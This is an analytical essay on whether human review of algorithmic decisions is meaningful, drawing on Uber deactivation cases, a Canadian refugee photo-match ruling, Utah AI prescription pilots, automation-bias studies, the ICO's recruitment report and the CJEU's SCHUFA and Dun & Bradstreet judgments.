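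The dispute was mainly about whether Uber had to explain the deactivations to the drivers. Article 15 entitled them to information about the logic involved only if the decisions fell under Article 22. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that they did. Uber had not shown that the manual checks in Kraków were more than symbolic, and it had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers. The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

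In effect, the company had to prove that its staff's involvement was meaningful, and an organisation chart showing two reviewers was not enough. The lack of contact with the drivers also matters for the fourth step of a supporting system, where other evidence comes in. A driver might have an innocent explanation for a series of odd trips, such as a shared phone or a faulty location signal. If both reviewers see only the trip data that caused the flag and neither hears from the driver, the second adds little to the first, because they can check that the software applied its rules correctly but have no grounds for reaching a different view of what happened.

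In a later and much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with poor customer reviews, and had permanently deactivated those whose reviews stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. A French human rights group filed the complaint behind the case in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

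Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026). That could be true and still not answer the authority's finding about the suspensions. If software suspends a driver on Friday and a member of staff lifts the suspension on Monday, a human has reviewed the case, but the driver has still lost a weekend's income through a decision no human made. A company that calls the suspension provisional and treats only the later human verdict as the decision overlooks the effect the suspension has already had.

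### A photo match before a refugee tribunal

In the Canadian case of Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, the people making the decision had far more time and authority than a bank clerk. The two women had received refugee status in 2017 and 2018 as Somalis fleeing the militant group Al-Shabaab. In October 2020 the government applied to take that status away. It submitted photographs of two Kenyan women who had entered Canada on study permits shortly before the refugee claims, and argued that Barre and Hosh were those women. The Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal hearing the case, compared the pictures, found "great similarities" and agreed.

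Canada's Federal Court (2022), which reviewed the tribunal's decision, never established that the evidence came from facial recognition, although Palmiotto presents the case as an example of such evidence. The women alleged that the border agency had found the photographs with software from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The government replied that there was no evidence of this and refused to explain how it had made the match. Keung (2022) reports in *Did Canada use facial-recognition software to strip two refugees of their status?* that the agency denies using the technology. The lawyers' association CILA nevertheless counts the case among several in which it accuses the authorities of concealing facial recognition from the courts.

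The tribunal's reasoning on this point was weak. It held that the agency would certainly not use Clearview, because the company had stopped offering its services in Canada in July 2020. But the women argued that the photographs dated from 2016 and 2017, and the tribunal never asked when anyone had compared them. It also accepted that the Privacy Act allowed the government to keep its methods secret. But the provision it cited covers information that the federal police obtain while working for a province or municipality, and there was no sign that the federal police were involved.

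Justice Avvy Go set the decision aside in July 2022. She reasoned that if software had produced the match, its reliability might be in question, especially for two women of colour, and that even if an analyst had produced it, the tribunal should have found that out before admitting the evidence. In two earlier cases the government had explained how it compared the photographs, so the court could assess the tribunal's findings.

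The women had based their point about reliability on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which commercial software misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men from photographs. Matching two faces is a different task, so the figures are a reason to ask how well a matching tool works on Black women, but they do not give its error rate.

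The method matters for another reason, even if the software is good and a human checks its result. Suppose that one stranger in 10,000 looks enough like Ms Hosh to convince a careful official. An analyst who already suspected one particular student, and then found such a likeness, would have strong evidence. But software that searched 100,000 permit photographs would find about ten such strangers and show the closest to the official, who would sincerely see great similarities. The official's comparison is therefore a much weaker check than it seems, because the software has already selected for resemblance. The tribunal could not tell how much the likeness proved without knowing whether there was a search and how large it was.

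Justice Go also criticised how the tribunal handled the rest of the evidence. The tribunal believed the Kenyan students had never attended their courses, but did not address an email in which one deferred her studies to January 2017, or records of three compliance reviews the other had completed. In Ms Barre's case, it admitted that it could not compare ears and hair, which were covered in one picture, and relied on the nose, mouth and eyes. It did not explain which similarities went beyond those common among ethnic Somalis, who live in Kenya as well as Somalia.

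The court sent the case back to a different panel without declaring the women to be Somali. Similar disputes have continued. In February 2023 the Federal Court (2023) ruled on the case of Nadia Saed Abdulle, which also depended on whether a refugee claimant was the same person as someone who had arrived on a student visa.

The tribunal's involvement was meaningful by most of the criteria in the European and British guidance. It had full authority, held a hearing, looked at the photographs itself and considered other documents. But it did not know how the match had been made, and the British draft's requirement that reviewers understand a system's limitations is most useful here. A reviewer can hardly understand those limitations when another part of the government will not reveal whether a system was used.

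### From approval to weekly samples in Utah

A system can also be designed to start as support and become automated later. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

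The legal basis is a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It relaxes certain state rules for twelve months and disclaims state endorsement of the product. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, which the parties can change only by signed amendment. It may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm caused by the system's outputs.

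Neither the GDPR nor its British version governs this pilot, but the British criteria help to show what changes at each stage, even if the software stays the same. The 100th patient gets a prescription that a physician has approved, so the system supports a human decision, provided the physician really considers the case. The 101st patient gets a prescription from software, and the review comes after the decision has taken effect, which is too late to count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft. After the 500th patient there are only spot checks, which the draft also rejects, and most patients may never have a physician look at their case.

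In the first stage, the reviews both protect the patient and test the software. Later they mainly test the software, although a physician who finds a bad prescription can still contact the patient, and a few days of the wrong cream will rarely do lasting harm. For a narrow, low-risk task, this is a sensible way to collect evidence before removing a safeguard, and it is certainly better than relying on the developer's own tests.

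The evidence from 100 patients is limited, however. Even if the physician found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, because a system with that error rate has roughly a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 cases (0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05). Finding no mistakes in 500 patients would lower that figure to about 0.6%. Both calculations assume that the physician notices every mistake, but a physician who approves prescriptions out of habit would report none even if the system made many.

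An earlier Utah pilot gives some idea of what such reviews find. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In May, Doctronic published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has begun an independent review.

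In the first phase, doctors disagreed with 9% of the renewals the software recommended, or six to seven of every 100 requests. This suggests that they were doing some of the work, although Doctronic's Matt Pavelle described the phase as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". If the software performed no better in the later stages, renewals like these would go to the pharmacy first, and a doctor would see them afterwards or not at all.

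## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Agreement rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The 91% agreement between Doctronic's physicians and its software could arise either because the physicians considered every request and the software made a mistake in about one case in eleven, or because they turned down every eleventh request without reading it.

Suppose a bank's software recommends approval or refusal for 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. Two clerks each review all 1,000 and override the software 50 times.

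| | Agreement with the software | Errors corrected | New errors made | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | – | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Clerk A | 95% | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Clerk B | 95% | 5 | 45 | 90 |

Both clerks have the same agreement rate, but clerk A cuts the number of wrong decisions by more than half, while clerk B nearly doubles it. Clerk B still does better than chance, since 50 random overrides would catch only two or three errors. But overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, which is difficult when only one recommendation in 20 is wrong.

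A low agreement rate is therefore no better as evidence than a high one. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) criticises official guidance that treats a decision as solely automated when humans agree with the software too often. Green argues that officials who distrust an algorithm enough to want staff to override it regularly should improve it or stop using it. A quota of overrides would also reward clerk B as much as clerk A.

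### The same file with a different score

The bank could also test whether the score decides the outcome. It could show 100 files near the cut-off of 550 to two similar groups of clerks, giving each file a score of 580 for the first group and 540 for the second. Say the first group approves 70 and the second approves 30. Assuming that a higher score never makes a clerk stricter, the score decided the outcome in 40 cases, and the other 60 would have come out the same with either score. If the first group had approved all 100 and the second none, the clerks would have been following the score in every case. If both had approved 50, the score would have made no difference.

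This test measures how much the score influences the clerk. An employer or a bank also needs to check the accuracy of overrides to see whether the clerk improves the result, because a clerk can resist the score's influence and still decide badly.

In American courts, officials use worksheets to calculate the sentences that guidelines recommend, and they sometimes make mistakes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used these mistakes as a natural experiment, comparing otherwise similar cases. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low changed the sentences judges gave.

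Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two AI recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently from one attempt to the next. Generic AI-written CVs also scored higher than CVs written by people, even when the AI-written ones lacked obvious information. If a recruiter mostly follows the score, an applicant's chances depend partly on which attempt's score the recruiter sees.

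People can follow such advice closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants without AI advice selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI made recommendations, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. That figure is a maximum, not an average, but the comparison with unaided choices shows the effect of the advice far better than an agreement rate would. *BiasLab* also tested language models on workplace questions and found that they leaned consistently to one side on topics such as employment gaps. A recruiter who asks a chatbot how much a three-year gap matters may therefore adopt its preference without ever seeing a score.

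### Green's review of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green compared the role these policies give people with research on how people use such tools, and concluded that people cannot reliably perform that role.

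One reason reviewers fail to correct a system's errors is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to other information. It leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias but does not remove it, and explaining how an algorithm reached its result can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

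Green also found evidence of selective reliance, where reviewers follow the software for some people and not for others. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An employer or court that checks only whether reviewers agree with the software too often would miss this harm, because it comes from the overrides.

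Green also criticises oversight rules for making flawed systems look safe and shifting blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to submit the justification for public approval.

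Some of the research Green reviewed was positive. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect to investigate, overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green left open how far better design could improve oversight. Later studies have begun to separate the reasons reviewers fail, and their findings vary more than those in the review.

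### What a recommendation added in Kentucky

Albright's study concerns the difference between a prediction and a recommendation. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Before June 2011, judges could see whether the algorithm rated a defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high, but they got no advice on what to do. A new policy then kept the same method of calculating risk but recommended that judges set no money bail (a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail) for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

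Albright used court data from 2011 to 2013 to compare changes in decisions for defendants who now received a lenient recommendation with changes for high-risk defendants, who did not. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and by about 40% for moderate-risk defendants just below the high-risk boundary.

Part of this increase may have occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used the rating, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. Albright estimated that judges had used the ratings in about 80% of cases before the reform. After correcting for the rest, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.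 A second check looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, because their ratings would have given judges little new information. Lenient decisions rose for this group too, by about 15 percentage points.

Since the judges had learned nothing new about these defendants, better predictions cannot explain the change. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, and some of the blame falls on whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Judges may have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or it may have changed their own views of what mattered.

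The bank clerk who worries about how a decision will look on file is in a similar position, and Albright's result suggests that a screen showing "refuse" will influence the clerk more than one showing only "540". This adds fear of blame to Green's account, which mostly concerns the limits of human attention and judgement. Training will do little to reduce that fear, but the organisation can change what it recommends and whom it blames.

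Albright's study measures how the recommendation influenced decisions but does not establish whether they improved. In Kentucky, more people avoided money bail because of the recommendation. Advice from the same kind of system could equally lead to more detention.

### Most judges' overrides made things worse

Whether overrides improve decisions is harder to measure, because a decision can prevent the outcome that would test it. A defendant who stays in jail, for example, cannot miss a court date. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, which they often overrode.

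Their method relies on the near-random assignment of defendants to judges, some of whom release many more people than others. The researchers took all defendants below a certain risk score, observed how misconduct varied between strict and lenient judges, and extrapolated to a judge who would release everyone in the group. This estimated the misconduct that would have followed if the algorithm alone had released everyone below that score. They repeated the calculation for many scores so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If the rates differed, a lenient judge would look unskilled merely for releasing more people.

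On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin to choose their overrides.

The two groups had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, although fewer of the skilled judges had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an auditor could not have told the groups apart by counting overrides.

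Angelova and colleagues trace the difference to information the algorithm lacked. Skilled judges used it to improve their predictions, while it mostly added noise to the others' predictions. In a survey, skilled judges attached more importance to mental health, drug or alcohol problems and money, and less skilled judges to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they became much more likely to detain low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The evidence on these mechanisms is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that both groups used the information on paper in much the same way.

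Green had described human overrides as typically harmful, and this was true of most of these judges. But a rule against all overrides would also have blocked those of the 10% who improved on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct oversight policy, because a policy's effect depends on who the reviewers are.

Poor overrides are awkward for the law because a judge who reads the file, understands the score and has full authority to reject it is meaningfully involved by any ordinary standard, even if the judge's overrides are worse than random. There are other reasons to involve such a person, such as having somebody who can hear the defendant and answer for the decision. But an organisation should not present the review as protection against the software's errors until it has checked the results.

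Bail decisions are also easier to assess than many others, because judges in the city had one lawful aim, to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, and the courts recorded the misconduct. For many other decisions there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this makes automation bias difficult to prove in a particular case, because proving it requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

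### Recruiters and bankers who got a warning

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany.

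The applicants were real people who came from a group of 528 volunteers. Earlier that year the volunteers had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers trained software on the results to predict who would do well at the adding task or repay the money. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

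Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair software and 477 to receive advice from the generic software. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many points each characteristic had added or subtracted.

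The warning made no apparent difference. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether it came from the generic software or the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic software. The 55% figure is hard to interpret on its own, because choosing at random between two applicants would match the advice about half the time. The more important finding is that the rate did not fall when the advice was discriminatory.

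Professionals in the experiment also relied on the software selectively. With the fair software, they showed less gender bias but just as much bias over nationality. Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they overrode fair advice in ways that suited that preference. Hiring decisions may therefore still be unfair even when the employer buys a fair system.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy unit, took the experiment to mean that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The software added its bias to the professionals' own, but their stated preferences influenced their choices no more and no less with AI advice than when they decided alone.

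The result is a problem for rules that rely on awareness, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, because the participants knew about the tool's specific bias. Later interviews with 13 of them revealed some of the reasons. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the tool.

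### Where a reviewer can add something

The experiment may also have made good review unusually difficult, because participants saw only the characteristics that the generic software had already used. They had no cover letter and nobody to call, so they lacked the kind of information that the best bail judges used. They could still have discounted gender and nationality, which the fair version ignored, but they could not find out whether a three-year gap had a good explanation.

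Other work on professionals also suggests that extra information matters. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not help radiologists make correct decisions more often on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. They also cite research showing that hiring managers who overrode test results often ended up with worse hires. Managers meet candidates, so having extra information is evidently not enough. Reviewers also have to know which parts of it are predictive, and a candidate's charm in an interview may not be.

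Requiring reviewers to reach a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's advice can also help. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of the algorithm under this rule. A recruiter who notes "invite" and then sees a score of 35 has a reason to look again, whereas one who sees the score first may never form their own view. This takes longer, because the recruiter must read every file before getting any help from the software.

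It would be useful to know how well these measures work with language models, which can supply a fluent argument along with a score. Reviewers may spot a weak argument more easily than a wrong number, or they may find it more persuasive. The earlier finding that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice is a reason to test the measures with language models before relying on them.

### *Recruitment Rewired*

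The UK regulator, the ICO, found that many hiring managers probably do not open the file, unlike reviewers in experiments. It gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published its report, *Recruitment rewired*, on 31 March 2026.

According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the report, staff looked for likely users of automated hiring tools through web searches and the case studies on more than ten suppliers' websites. They read the employers' privacy notices and careers pages, then chose a range of sectors, suppliers and stages of recruitment. The ICO contacted 37 employers, met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. Employers described their processes and supplied documents such as impact assessments, and some demonstrated their tools.

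Employers used the tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduates or school leavers with short CVs. The software scored applications, games, psychometric tests and interview answers, usually before a candidate had met anyone. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. At the six minutes per application assumed in the earlier hiring example, reading them all would take one person 1,000 hours.

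Most of the employers called their tools decision support because hiring managers reviewed the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. In one case the tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review them all, but concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human had clicked the button.

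The regulator concluded that 16 of the 37 employers (43%) were probably making solely automated decisions, and wrote to each with reasons and recommendations. It saw no clear evidence of such decisions at the others and sent them general advice. The report's broader statement that employers in practice used the tools to make solely automated decisions is therefore not a finding against every participant.

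Employers who wrongly believed that a human was deciding had generally not set up the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes a privacy policy that said only that screening "may be automated". Another employer told rejected candidates they could ask for a human review, but had no procedure for carrying one out. Employers almost always reported that candidates rarely challenged a rejection, and the ICO could not explain why.

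Some practice was better. Many employers had asked suppliers about bias testing or run their own trials, and a few reviewed outcomes regularly. The regulator saw no use of emotion detection in video interviews. But one employer used a chat-based assessment that rated candidates red, amber or green, and the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* lists among the employer's failings that it did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates rated red. Counting those offers would have been a simple first check on whether reviewers ever departed from the tool's results, though it could not show whether they were right to.

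In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO said employers can either involve a human meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, including those with low scores, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. These safeguards resemble those in Article 22(3) of the GDPR and include telling candidates about the decision. The ICO also asked employers to test regularly for bias and explain clearly how they use automation, and asked suppliers to review how they design and market their tools.

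The first option is demanding. According to the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, if software ranks the candidates who pass a minimum score, and a manager interviews the top few and rejects the rest without considering each application, those rejections are still automated. A company with 10,000 applicants will probably find the safeguards cheaper than 1,000 hours of reading, especially if few candidates use them. A candidate who asks for a review then depends on a reviewer who may be as inclined to follow the score as the professionals in the Commission's experiment were.

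All 16 employers agreed to act on the recommendations, and the regulator asked them for evidence that they had done so. Participation was voluntary, but the 16 meetings and 21 exchanges account for all 37 employers the regulator contacted. The main weakness is that the regulator relied on what employers chose to show it and did not carry out an audit or investigation.

Because the ICO picked employers that seemed likely to use these tools, the 43% figure cannot be generalised to all British employers. A survey of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc found that 37% automated rejections entirely, but that figure is self-reported. The ICO named no employers and did not study outcomes, so its report cannot show how many suitable people missed out on a job, or whether managers who read the low-scoring applications would have chosen better.

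The EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, according to *Automated Recruitment*, a December 2026 article by the compliance company Privacy Track. Data protection authorities can order employers to hand over records. If they ask for logs showing which applications managers opened and what happened to candidates whose scores managers overrode, they could test how managers review applications as well as test the labels.

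## When a score handed to a human is already the decision

The law may not treat the manager's choice as the decision, in which case logs of what managers open and override matter less. In the loan example, the agency calculates a score of 540, the bank's software recommends refusal and the clerk signs the letter. Any of these three steps could be the decision that Article 22 covers. If it is the signing of the letter, the article applies only when the clerk's involvement was not meaningful. But if the score is already the decision, even careful work by the clerk may not prevent the article from applying, because no human at the agency took part in calculating the score.

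Binns and Veale called this the problem of locating decisions and found no easy answer in case law or guidance. The problem predates the GDPR. Davis and Schwemer point out that Bygrave wrote in 2001 about the difficulty of telling decisions from other processes under the 1995 Directive. Bygrave has since distinguished decisions from stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off decision making". A credit score looks like preparation, and credit agencies have long described it that way.

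### A €5,000 loan from TeamBank

In July 2018 a German woman applied for a €5,000 EasyCredit loan from the lender TeamBank. TeamBank asked SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, for her score. According to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA sent a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by her.

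She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

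In October 2021 that court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), asking whether calculating such a score "already constitutes" a decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA.

### Why the Court looked past the bank

The Court considered the three elements of Article 22(1) in order. It held that "decision" was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation, partly because Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". The second element, that the decision be solely automated, was easily met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling.

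The CJEU considered the bank's behaviour only under the third element, the effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that the score significantly affected the applicant and played a "determining role" in the granting of credit, so the calculation was itself a decision.

The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then have made no decision and would not owe the woman an explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score. The Court saw a risk that the companies would get around Article 22 altogether.

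After the ruling, agencies' scores that qualify as decisions are unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court found only one German provision that might authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and it regulated how companies use scores without mentioning how agencies produce them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether that provision was sufficient. German legislators have since worked on a replacement, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

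The Court did not discuss one awkward practical consequence. Article 22(3) entitles people to human intervention "on the part of the controller". If the controller is the agency, its employee can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan. That decision belongs to the bank's clerk, who does not know how the agency calculated the score. A borrower who wants the score corrected and the loan granted has to approach both companies.

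### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court set no threshold for when a score is decisive. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Anja Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, a paper for the think tank cep, observed that the judgment left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

The phrase "in almost all cases" is less precise than it sounds. Suppose three banks each receive 100 applications from people with low scores:

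| | Refused | Would have been refused even with a good score | Refused because of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 97 | 10 | 87 |
| Bank B | 97 | 90 | 7 |
| Bank C | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Banks A and B both refuse almost everyone with a low score. At bank A the score is usually the reason. At bank B most of these applicants also earn too little to afford the instalments, so a better score would have helped only seven of them. Bank C turns down 20 people because of their scores, nearly three times as many as bank B, even though it often lends to people with low scores and few lawyers would say that the score determines its decisions.

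A court that looked at overall refusal rates would probably apply Article 22 to scores sent to banks A and B, but not to bank C. If it looked instead at each individual refusal, it would protect the 20 people at bank C and most of those at bank A, but few at bank B. The CJEU's reasoning has elements of both approaches, because the court used a general finding about refusals to decide a dispute about one woman's loan.

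The agency also has to calculate the score before it knows how the bank will use it. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA handles about 320,000 enquiries a day from lenders, landlords, phone companies and others. SCHUFA cannot tell from an enquiry whether the client will treat the score as a cut-off or as one factor among many. It could ask clients how they use the score, or set conditions in its contracts, but its own compliance with the law would then depend on the clients.

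TeamBank's case was easier because SCHUFA had built a scorecard specifically for EasyCredit, using TeamBank's own experience of defaults, and could hardly claim not to know what the score was for.

The judgment also concerns a chain of three parties. The Court did not address whether its reasoning applies when a bank calculates the score itself and gives it to its own clerk. The gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller there, because the same company knows the formula and refuses the loan. In that case, the test of meaningful human involvement could provide most of the protection needed, if it is applied strictly.

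### Does a broad reading empty the word "solely"?

Davis and Schwemer argued for a broad reading in June 2023, six months before the judgment. The Advocate General, who advises the Court on how to decide a case, had already taken a similar view of credit scores. Davis and Schwemer's reading also covers recommendations.

They relied on the purpose of the rule as well as the reference to a "measure" in Recital 71. They thought it would be absurd if a company could escape Article 22 by adding a person whose involvement made no practical difference. They also quoted the European Commission's 1992 warning that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. They expected the Court to close the loophole because it usually interprets data protection law in favour of the individual.

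The obvious objection is that the legislator wrote "solely" in Article 22, and judges are supposed to give every word in a law some meaning. If the article can apply even when a human makes a considered final choice, it is hard to see what "solely" adds.

Davis and Schwemer reply that the human's choice stays outside Article 22, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But the process may contain an earlier decision that software made alone, and Article 22 covers that one. The clerk's letter and the agency's score are then two decisions, and a lawyer has to test each separately.

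This answers the objection grammatically, but "solely" would then exclude little beyond the human's own decision. No human takes part in most calculations, so almost any score, ranking or recommendation is "solely automated" when considered in isolation. Whether the rule applied would depend almost entirely on the requirement of a significant effect.

Davis and Schwemer accept this and see it as an advantage. They think a court would ask how much the automated output affected the person, and would no longer have to ask whether the human involvement was meaningful. In their view, the European guidelines did not properly justify the test of meaningful involvement.

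That advantage is smaller than it looks, because a court can rarely measure the effect of a score without finding out what the clerk did with it. The score had a limited effect if the clerk read the applicant's letter, phoned her and often approved people with low scores, but a large one if the clerk signed whatever the software proposed. Davis and Schwemer themselves say that the software contributes more to the outcome when the human contributes less. A court therefore needs much the same evidence under either test, but under the broad reading an agency that never meets the borrower may have to answer for the result.

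The SCHUFA judgment established that an automated decision can come before a human one, and that a company cannot avoid Article 22 merely by calling its output preparatory. But the Court did not hold that every recommendation is a decision. LEGALESE, the case-finding tool that Davis and Schwemer discuss, would fall under the judgment only if its results largely determined whether people got their benefits. An official who used it to find precedents and then distinguished all of them would hardly be relying strongly on it.

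Palmiotto welcomes the judgment but considers the case clear-cut, because the evidence showed that the bank left itself no real discretion. She expects "determining role" to be harder to apply in other fields. In asylum cases, for instance, an official may receive a dialect analysis along with an interview and identity documents, and there may be no finding like "almost all cases" to show how much the analysis influenced the decision.

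### Explaining a refused €10 phone contract

If the score is a decision, the agency has to explain it. The CJEU described what the explanation should contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as too low.

The agency told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the information it sent her, her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again. The expert in that second case thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data led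 to the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court thought that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step was concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The company has to explain which of the person's data it used, and how, in a way that the person can understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data.

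The agency might tell the borrower with a score of 540 that it would have been 575 without three late payments. She would then know that the late payments had put her below the bank's cut-off of 550, and that it was worth telling the bank about her employer's bankruptcy. The formula would have been a more complete explanation but much less useful to most people.

Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the result it had given CK and the one behind the refusal. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

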